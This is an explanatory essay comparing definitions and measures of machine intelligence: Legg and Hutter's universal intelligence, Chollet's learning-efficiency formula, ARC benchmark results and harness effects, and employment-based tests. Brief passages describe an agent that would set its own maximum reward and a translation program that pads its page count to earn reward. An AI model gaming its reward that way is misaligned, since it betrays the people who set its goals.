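Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros repeatedly, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program. *K*(μ) is the complexity of a description of the environment μ. The environment's weight is 2^(−*K*(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with a complexity of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, which is the chance of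 producing a particular 10-bit program by typing 10 bits at random.

The complete formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments, with each reward multiplied by that environment's weight.

This formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. A program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation does better in almost every environment. Remembering one more round helps it in environments that reward alternating between two actions. Planning ahead helps too. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward in every round and climbing earns nothing, but the ride down earns more than two rounds of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, except when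 it climbs by accident.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores lower than the simple record-keeping program because chess has only a tiny weight in the score and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they think some learning programs might do better than people.

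AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment it could be in. It weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, because these weights are impossible to calculate exactly, so it serves as a theoretical upper limit for real agents.

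### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, games A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 4 and 5 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) A specialist plays A perfectly and can't play the others at all. A generalist is mediocre at A but very good at B and C.

| Game | *K* | Weight | Specialist's *V* | Generalist's *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.9 |
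| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |

The specialist scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The generalist scores 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/16 × 0.9 + 1/32 × 0.9, which is about 0.21. The specialist therefore ranks higher, even though it scores zero in two of the three games.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure *K* on a "reference machine", which plays the role of the programming language. Suppose another machine has a built-in command that makes game B very easy to describe, and on this machine the complexities of A, B and C are 5, 2 and 4. The specialist now scores only 1/32, or about 0.03, while the generalist scores 1/32 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/16 × 0.9, or about 0.30. The generalist's score is now almost ten times the specialist's, although both agents play every game as they did before.

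### Which reference machine?

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change the ranking. Their defence begins with a well-known theorem that any such machine can imitate any other if it has a translator program, so switching machines can't raise the complexity of anything by more than the length of the translator. An extra 1,000 bits makes almost no difference when compressing a file of a billion bits, but in Legg and Hutter's formula it would divide an environment's weight by 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

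Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad this can get by building reference machines that make AIXI behave foolishly. On one of them, AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from some fixed routine will bring it zero reward forever. It never tests this belief because the test looks too dangerous, so it never learns that the belief is false. It abandons the routine only if it expects almost no reward from following it. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the routine gets every third bit right, AIXI will keep following the routine, even though it would do better by tossing a coin.

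An AIXI built on such a reference machine can score almost as low as possible when an ordinary machine sets the weights. Changing the machine that sets the weights can also give an unchanged AIXI a low score. For example, an environment could give zero reward forever after the first action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable reference machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

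Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, so a defender of the measure could insist on a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggested using only very simple machines, and expected that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the method gave no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't help either, since someone still has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the measure's virtues in 2007, but by 2015 Leike and Hutter were calling it "entirely subjective". The informal definition survives this objection, because an agent can still be good at achieving goals in many environments. But there is no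 single correct way to add up its successes, so the formula can rank two agents only after someone has chosen a machine.

### The weight on simple environments

Even if everyone agrees on the machine, the weights are very unequal. Game A has 73% of the total weight in the first version of the example, which is why the specialist won. When there are infinitely many environments, their weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of them must likewise account for nearly all of the total. Legg and Hutter say that the short programs contribute by far the most.

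Simple environments can be hard. The rules of Go fit on a page, but people spend their lives trying to master the game. If simple environments were always easy, giving them more weight would be a serious flaw. An environment can also be complex but easy, if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter deliberately weight environments by complexity and ignore difficulty, because they want to reward good use of Occam's razor.

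The objection is stronger for work, because no short program describes a hospital ward or a law firm. If the shortest description of a particular job took 1,000 bits, which is surely far too few, then going from complete failure to perfect success at that job would raise an agent's score by at most 1 part in 2^1000. A very high score does imply success in most simple environments, and an agent that learned so well there would probably learn some jobs too. But that is a prediction about the agent that doesn't follow from the formula and would need evidence.

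Alexander proposes a different way to compare agents, in which each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward there, regardless of the margin. The generalist would beat the specialist by two votes to one, on either reference machine. Counting votes doesn't work with infinitely many environments, so Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which groups of environments are large enough to win. In the interesting ultrafilters, no single environment decides every election, and no finite group can decide one either, so the thousand simplest environments could all vote for one agent without affecting the result. That seems as extreme as Legg and Hutter's weighting, in the opposite direction. Mathematicians can prove that such ultrafilters exist but can't construct one, so nobody could actually carry out the comparison. Alexander says that a chess rating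 is infinitely more practical, but his aim was to prove theorems about intelligence.

### Approximating the measure

More basically, universal intelligence is hard to use because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't double as a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Statisticians check whether a sequence is random by looking for many kinds of pattern, but if they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could design a sequence that passed them all and still followed a rule. Legg and Hutter would rather define the ideal precisely and then look for better tests of it.

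Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generate random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for randomness. Each program serves as an environment in which the agent plays a fixed number of rounds, and the agent's score is its average reward over the whole sample. They don't need to calculate *K*, because random sampling already gives shorter programs more weight by generating them more often, with each extra bit halving a program's chance of being generated.

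Some programs would run forever, and no method can identify all of them in advance, so Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a single round. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. Legg and Veness also run each program twice, reversing the rewards the second time, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. An agent that sought out punishment would score below zero.

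The measure can be approximated, but the approximation still depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Veness explain that a language designed for handling lists would favour agents that are good with lists. The simple language they use, BF, produces small abstract puzzles similar to those in IQ tests. An agent's score on these puzzles may be a fair estimate of its universal intelligence relative to BF but a poor guide to how well it would do office work.

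### Computing costs and Block's machine

An agent's score also doesn't depend on how much computing it does. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent has unlimited time for each turn. A program that takes a century over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second each. Other researchers have included efficiency in their definitions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

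Legg and Hutter reject the idea that a definition of intelligence should account for the resources an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They add that if limited resources are unavoidable, a definition doesn't need to mention them. The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size. The second point is weaker, because their formula would give a perfect score to a machine too slow to finish anything in our lifetimes. For anyone who wants to use the machine, its speed matters as much as its answers. Legg and Hutter do reward one kind of efficiency, since agents that learn from fewer observations start collecting rewards sooner. Chollet goes further and argues that developers can produce skill with enough training.

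McCarthy thought that when a program needs far more computation than a person to do the same task, its designers don't understand the mechanisms involved. He wrote that the chess programs of his day substituted computation for understanding.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a conversation as well as a person by looking up each reply in an enormous table. It would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Yet the machine doesn't seem to think about anything it is asked. If Block is right, behaviour alone can't show that a system is intelligent.

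Legg and Hutter don't care whether a machine with a very high score uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table, because it can solve a huge range of problems either way. Leike and Hutter prove that a table can do well on their version of the measure, which gives later rewards less and less weight. The table stores what AIXI would do in every possible situation during the first *k* rounds, and the agent can do anything after that. If *k* is large enough, the remaining rewards hardly count, and the table's score comes as close to AIXI's as one likes.

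No one will build this table, because ten possible observations per round give 10^30 different histories after 30 rounds, far more than any computer could store. But the table only has to be possible in principle to count as an objection to the definition. How serious the objection is depends on what the definition is for. The table should trouble a psychologist who wants an explanation, but not a customer who just wants answers. So Legg and Hutter's definition suits prediction better than explanation, and in this respect it comes closest to treating intelligence as a kind of usefulness.

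### Is any agent best everywhere?

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to threaten the idea of general ability. Roughly, they show that if every possible problem counts equally, every method does equally well on average. Suppose a program has to predict three bits, one at a time, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. Whatever rule it follows, it will get half of its predictions right on average, because the next bit is as likely to be 0 as 1 regardless of the earlier bits. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

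Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply, because their measure doesn't weight all environments equally. A world that favours simple patterns gives agents something to learn. This reply is correct, but it makes the choice of weights even more important. Leike and Hutter prove a related result: for any agent, no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If two agents would act differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both to that point and then gives the first the maximum reward forever and the second none. Without weights, we can't even say that AIXI is better than an agent that acts at random.

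The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed weighting environments and goals by how much they matter in practice, instead of looking for weights that favour no agent. Legg and Veness mention a similar option, a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that an agent would be as likely to meet each problem in the test as outside it. They didn't try this, because such a machine would be much harder to build.

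In the worked example, suppose that an agent will spend 10% of its time on game A and 45% on each of the others. The generalist then scores 0.86 and the specialist 0.10, which seems a better result than the one from counting bits. But for a company that needs an agent to play A 98% of the time and the other two games 1% each, the specialist scores 0.98 and the generalist about 0.51. Goertzel's approach is therefore not neutral, because whoever applies it has to decide whose practice determines the weights. Weights based on one company's needs make the score close to a measure of how useful the agent would be to that company, while weights based on the problems that people in general face make it closer to what we ordinarily mean by intelligence.

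### From achieving goals to being useful

Universal intelligence also measures success at goals that someone else has chosen, because the reward comes from the environment. Changing how the environments are weighted would not alter this. The phrase "the ability to achieve goals" can therefore mislead, since it sounds like the ability to get what one wants.

Legg and Hutter had a good reason for putting rewards outside the agent's control. If agents could set their own rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum in every round, which they compare to taking drugs. They concede that a more accurate model would separate the goal from the rest of the environment, but the goal would still be outside the agent's control. Using the same rewards for all agents also makes them comparable.

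This definition suits people who want machines to do useful work. Alexander points out that the rewards could stand for gold from a mine or good ratings on a website, and that anyone who wants an AI to translate documents can design an environment that rewards translation. Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a high score would be a powerful, flexible technology with many potential uses.

The result is odd for agents with aims of their own. A mathematician who ignores the tester's rewards and keeps working on her theorem would get a low score, however brilliant the theorem. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without wanting to use its intelligence, but reply that nobody could observe this and that it would have no practical consequence. Their point about practical consequence is an appeal to usefulness, and the mathematician could object that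 anyone who looks at her work instead of her reward can see her theorem.

Success at a goal that someone else has set is still not the same as usefulness. Many of the environments in the formula reward things that nobody wants, such as pressing two buttons alternately. Even a tester with a real need may choose the wrong reward. A publisher who rewards a translation program for every page it finishes could end up with thousands of unreadable pages, which would be of no use to the publisher even though the program had fully achieved its goal.

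## Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Skill at chess is usually a sign of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess, and anyone who can learn to play it well can probably learn other difficult things. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because engineers programmed its ability to play. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that such a program only records the results of its engineers' thinking, and is no more intelligent than the paper on which somebody writes a proof. Chollet regards skill as a product of intelligence, and thinks a system can have skill without being intelligent.

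Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by giving the program practice. For example, a program could store every situation it meets in a video game along with a good move, and in a new situation copy the move from the most similar old one. With enough recorded play it could master any video game, but it would still fail in a situation unlike any it had stored.

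In 2019 Chollet thought the leading learning programs were more elaborate versions of this one. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet accepts measuring skill when skill is all anyone wants. Someone who needs a machine only to play chess should judge it by how well it plays. Measuring skill at known tasks is not enough for a household robot, because nobody can list in advance everything it will find in a stranger's kitchen.

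### Chollet's formula

Chollet turns his definition, efficiency in acquiring new skills, into a formula. For a single task, its simplified form is:

Intelligence = value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of this figure over a chosen range of tasks. The full version also averages over the courses of training a system might get, so a system scores lower if it learns a task only some of the time.

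Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already contains when training starts, so knowledge that doesn't help with the task hardly counts. Chollet measures prior knowledge with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that performs the task. If an adequate solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but 700 bits given what the system already contains, its prior knowledge is 0.3.

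Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Suppose two learners take the same 100 lessons, and one has learned everything by the tenth while the other needs all 100. Only the first ten lessons count as experience for the fast learner, but all 100 count for the slow learner, which lowers the slow learner's score.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the test solution that is missing from the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. If the simplest training rule also works in the test, the difficulty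 is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. The full formula also subtracts whatever the developer built in, so that built-in answers aren't counted as generalisation.

Whoever measures intelligence has to choose a numerical value for each task. Chollet calls this choice subjective and says that a measure of human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to people. He thinks universal intelligence was a mistaken attempt to find a single scale that avoids such choices. His own definition therefore depends slightly on usefulness, since people decide which skills matter before anyone measures how efficiently a system acquires them.

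Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence. Chollet offers it as a guide to designing tests, not as the one true definition. In practice, he advises choosing systems that can learn the same tasks and have similar prior knowledge, setting a skill level that all of them can reach, and seeing which reaches it with the least experience.

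### Ten examples or ten million

Suppose two programs learn to spot damaged parcels in photographs. They start with the same modest prior knowledge, and both end up right 95% of the time, but one needs ten labelled photographs and the other needs ten million. These invented figures show how the formula treats them, with the value of the task set at 1:

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
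| Labelled photographs | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Skill | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Intelligence on this task | 1.14 | 0.0475 |

The slow learner faces less generalisation difficulty because it has seen ten million photographs, so few kinds of damage in the test are new to it. Its experience is greater than 1 because it failed to absorb some information the first time, and the formula counts that information again each time it appears. The fast learner's score is 24 times the slow learner's.

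A warehouse owner choosing between the two programs today would have no reason to prefer either. The identity claim is therefore false on Chollet's definition, because the programs are equally useful but far apart in intelligence. The example also counts against the measurement claim, since nobody could tell from the sorted parcels which program had learned quickly. The causal claim can still hold, because if the warehouse changed its packaging next month, the fast learner would need about ten new photographs, while the slow one might need millions.

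An employer might still prefer a slow learner that already knows the job. A hospital that needs an operation done tomorrow will choose a surgeon with thirty years of practice over a brilliant student. The preference can be even more reasonable with software, because a company can train a program once and copy it. If a thousand warehouses share the slow parcel sorter, its training amounts to only 10,000 photographs per warehouse, whereas a thousand slow apprentices would each have to learn the whole job.

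A defender of Chollet can accept all of this, since he was defining intelligence and not what an employer should pay for. The defender can add that few jobs are predictable enough for anyone to know everything about them beforehand. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations weren't enough to teach a neural network to drive by ordinary supervised learning. This is evidence that becoming skilled at unpredictable jobs takes a great deal of training data, but it doesn't show that no amount would be enough.

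### Problems that need thought and no new information

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. A mathematician who spends thirty years on her theorems is a good reason for the doubt, because she may know all the axioms from the start and learn nothing new about the world while she works. The formula for efficiency uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run. A very short program could find any of her proofs by trying every possible proof in order, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. By this formula, anyone who knows the axioms already has nearly the whole solution, and finding the proof hardly counts as an achievement.

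Chollet acknowledges that he measures only the efficient use of information and suggests that others could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk. The AI researcher Pei Wang had already defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, a definition that Legg and Hutter included in their collection. Wang's definition suits the mathematician better. Her axioms settle the question in principle, but she can't try every proof, so she needs good judgement about which ones to try.

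AIXI has unlimited computing power and Block's table holds a reply to everything, so neither has to manage with too little, and neither would be intelligent in Wang's sense. That seems right for the table but is harder to accept for AIXI, which would outperform any real learner in most simple environments. Wang's definition also has no scale, so it can't be used to measure how much more intelligent the fast parcel sorter is than the slow one.

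### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also put learning first, but they want researchers to give up the term AGI. They require a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they list well-known definitions in a table with one fault for each. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They consider Chollet's and Hendrycks's definitions inconsistent because both treat human intelligence as general when it is specialised. The sentence from OpenAI's Charter appears twice, once attributed to another paper, and they call it inconsistent in one row and impossible to assess in the other.

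As an example of human specialisation, Goldfeder and colleagues point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied to this line of argument that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both could be right, because Hassabis is describing a brain without those limits.

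The charge of inconsistency does little to weaken Chollet's account, because he himself wrote that human cognition is general only "in a limited sense", and he measures intelligence over a chosen range of tasks. Dropping the word "general" would not change his formula. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a field. That may be a good reason to rename the goal, but it isn't an objection to measuring efficiency in learning.

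Their own goal is a system that can adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They propose to measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Speed can differ a great deal from Chollet's efficiency. A company with enough computers could run thousands of copies of a game at once and get through 45,000 years of practice in a few months, which might be fast but would be very inefficient by Chollet's measure. A measure of speed also ignores prior knowledge, so a system that already knew most of a job would get credit for learning it quickly. Measuring speed suits a customer, who mainly wants to know when the system will be ready.

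Goldfeder and colleagues include only tasks with "utility", to exclude endlessly many pointless ones, but they don't define the word. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible meanings. Without a definition, it is unclear which tasks that humans can't do a system would have to learn.

### What the ARC tests ask

In 2019 Chollet also published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles designed so that developers couldn't get a high score just by adding training data or built-in knowledge. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, one "before" and one "after". The solver must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, getting every square right within three attempts. In one puzzle a red shape slides until it touches a blue one, and in another the solver completes a symmetrical pattern.

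Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret so that nobody could prepare for them. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols. They assume only a basic grasp of objects, purposeful action, small numbers and simple geometry, which some developmental psychologists believe humans are born with. Nobody would pay for a solved puzzle, so ARC does not measure usefulness directly. But Chollet thought the designers of an ideal test should also check how well it predicts success at real tasks.

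The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests and released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. It reports that the best entry in that year's public contest solved 24% of the hidden puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2025, the best commercial model it had verified, Claude Opus 4.5 from the AI company Anthropic, solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's newer model had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original version.

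ARC-AGI-3, which followed in 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions they take. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. AI models at first scored near zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models in the spring of 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

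### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. It had connected the model to the games with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the state of a game to a model and passes the model's moves back. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

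| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as many did after the launch. Sol used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement.

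OpenAI had argued in July that scores under the Standard harness understated what its models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six. OpenAI's argument is strong if the aim is to measure ability and not just performance. The people in the foundation's study kept their memories from one move to the next. If they had lost their thoughts after every move and kept only their notes, many would probably have done worse without being any less intelligent.

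ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. A researcher comparing two models has good reason to use the Standard harness, but a customer will get the model together with its software and should care more about the other score.

A model can't be measured without a harness, because it would have no way to see the game or make a move. Chollet's formula suggests judging a harness by how much information about the task it contains. A way of preserving memory adds very little prior knowledge because it contains nothing about any particular game, but a manual for the game may contain most of the solution. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes both kinds of success. An agent running on GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels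 of the foundation's public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 out of 100 after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Gemini's score shows that it could follow good instructions, but is weak evidence of how it would have managed an unfamiliar game.

Other developers report near-perfect results with their own software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that scored 100% on the public games in July 2026. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5. Developers can study the public games as long as they like, so a perfect score on them is much weaker evidence of efficient learning than Astra's score on hidden games.

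Astra's efficiency is harder to dismiss than its headline score. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected even a winning AI to need much more exploration than a person. The result is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2019 view that such systems succeed only where they have dense examples to copy. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, suggested at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize doesn't claim that, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is far more open-ended.

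### Does evolution count as prior knowledge?

Counting actions measures only experience, but Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge. OpenAI had trained Astra on an enormous amount of material before it saw any of the games. A critic could say Astra seems to learn quickly only because it already knows so much. But a defender could say the same of people, whose ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years learning to deal with objects, space and other animals.

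Chollet's answer for humans is that evolution transmits information very slowly. Genes can record only facts that matter for survival and stay the same over very long periods, and other primates share most of what we are born knowing. No one can have inherited the rules of a new game. So the amount of relevant information that reached the learner matters, not the number of lives or the time that went into producing it.

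The same reasoning helps Astra. The formula excludes knowledge that has no bearing on the task, so the French history in Astra's training data shouldn't count against it in a game about moving coloured blocks. Any practice on similar games should count. Chollet took a stricter position in 2019, writing that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it at all. Taken literally, that rule would make every large language model ineligible for ARC.

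It is also hard to decide what kind of prior knowledge to count. Chollet distinguishes innate knowledge, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish, from innate strategies for learning. He wants testers to control for the knowledge, but considers the strategies part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is blurred, since the brain's navigation machinery could belong on either side. His formula doesn't draw the distinction, and counts as prior knowledge anything in the initial system that shortens the solution. If human learning strategies are part of human intelligence, it seems fair to treat the strategies that a model acquires in training as part of its intelligence too.

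That would leave only the model's knowledge of the task to subtract, which nobody outside the company can measure. Even if the foundation keeps its games secret, it can't rule out that a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar ones. Outsiders can therefore count the actions Astra needed, but they can't tell how much of the solution it had learned before it started playing.

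## Intelligence as the ability to do work that people pay for

Employers want to know whether a new worker will get the work done, and they rarely need to know how much of the job the worker had learned before starting. Many people would like to judge machines the same way. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job" rather than whether it can think.

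One good reason to hold this view is that paid work is extremely varied. A system that could do most of it would have to read contracts, calm angry customers, plan a week's deliveries and pick up the habits of a new office. Another is that the ability to do paid work is hard to fake. A developer can raise a model's test score by training it on thousands of similar puzzles, but a shopkeeper who pays for a set of accounts will find out whether they add up.

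Anyone who wants a single number for a system's ability also has to decide how much each task counts. Wages already give each kind of work a weight, and no AI researcher chose them. The other definitions handle weighting awkwardly. Legg and Hutter need a reference machine to set the weights, Chollet assigns values by judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten domains a weight of 10%. Aguilera Briones thinks the best defence of economic definitions is that they measure what society cares about, since AGI matters because of its effect on work.

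### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", a proposal that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. His sample of jobs, taken from an American listing service, included roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and asked what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

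But no single human does. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the test a bit "unfair" for this reason. MIRI imagines a vocational exam for every important job, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence, and doubts that anyone could pass a long list of them. But it suggests that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime on each skill, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train much faster. If so, the test really measures the ability to learn new jobs, which is close to Chollet's definition.

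In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues quote Nilsson's call for general-purpose systems that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special-purpose system for each. They adopted his goal because they thought human intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail. As an example of what to avoid, they give Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Adapting Watson to insurance or call-centre support would have required significant reprogramming, which they compare to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

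A company could still pass the employment test with a thousand Watsons, one for each job, and its customers might never notice. But if a new job came along, the company would have to build another Watson, while an educable system could learn the job. So passing the test is good evidence of general intelligence only if the testers know how the system came to do the jobs, or include jobs that nobody prepared it for.

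Success at one job is even weaker evidence of AGI. MIRI remarks that a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a capable self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google got its car to work partly by mapping almost every road in the country in advance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks it is unclear what an AGI would have to do, so he picks two specific applications and asks for a machine that does them as well as a person could be expected to. His test is much easier to run than Nilsson's list, but two narrow programs, one for each application, might pass it.

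Nilsson's test first required programs to perform human jobs, but as MIRI notes, he later decided it was enough that we could automate the jobs, whether or not anyone had. He expected many of today's jobs to disappear, as the making of buggy whips did. The change also deals with diners who prefer human waiters, since their preference doesn't make a robot less able to wait tables. But the definition loses some of its appeal, because an accountant can check a sale, whereas we can only estimate what a system could do if someone employed it. Aguilera Briones makes a similar complaint about forecasters who ask whether automating a role is feasible, which he thinks is hard to settle until somebody deploys the system.

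Nilsson wrote in *The Future of Work* that his own concern was AI's effect on employment, so the question mattered to him for more than measurement.

### What the Charter counts

OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets a stricter standard than Nilsson did, because a system has to outperform people, not just do their jobs acceptably. It also has to be "highly autonomous", which presumably excludes a program that needs someone to check every page. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) ask which humans such definitions refer to, since the Charter doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, an average person or one picked at random.

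It doesn't explain how to count "most economically valuable work" either. Suppose an economy consists of 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year, 30 clerks who earn $50,000 and 10 surgeons who earn $300,000. Two AI systems can each outperform people in two of the three occupations:

| Work the system can do | Share of occupations | Share of workers | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and clerical work | 67% | 90% | 52% |
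| Clerical work and surgery | 67% | 40% | 71% |

The two systems tie on Nilsson's fraction of jobs if each occupation counts once. The cleaning system is far ahead if we count workers, and the surgical system is ahead if we count pay. Fletcher and Khan describe a test that counts pay, the "Economic Turing Test" of Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to "AGI", and would use it once AI passes for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. Both systems would qualify, but the cleaning system would drop to 35% if surgeons' pay doubled.

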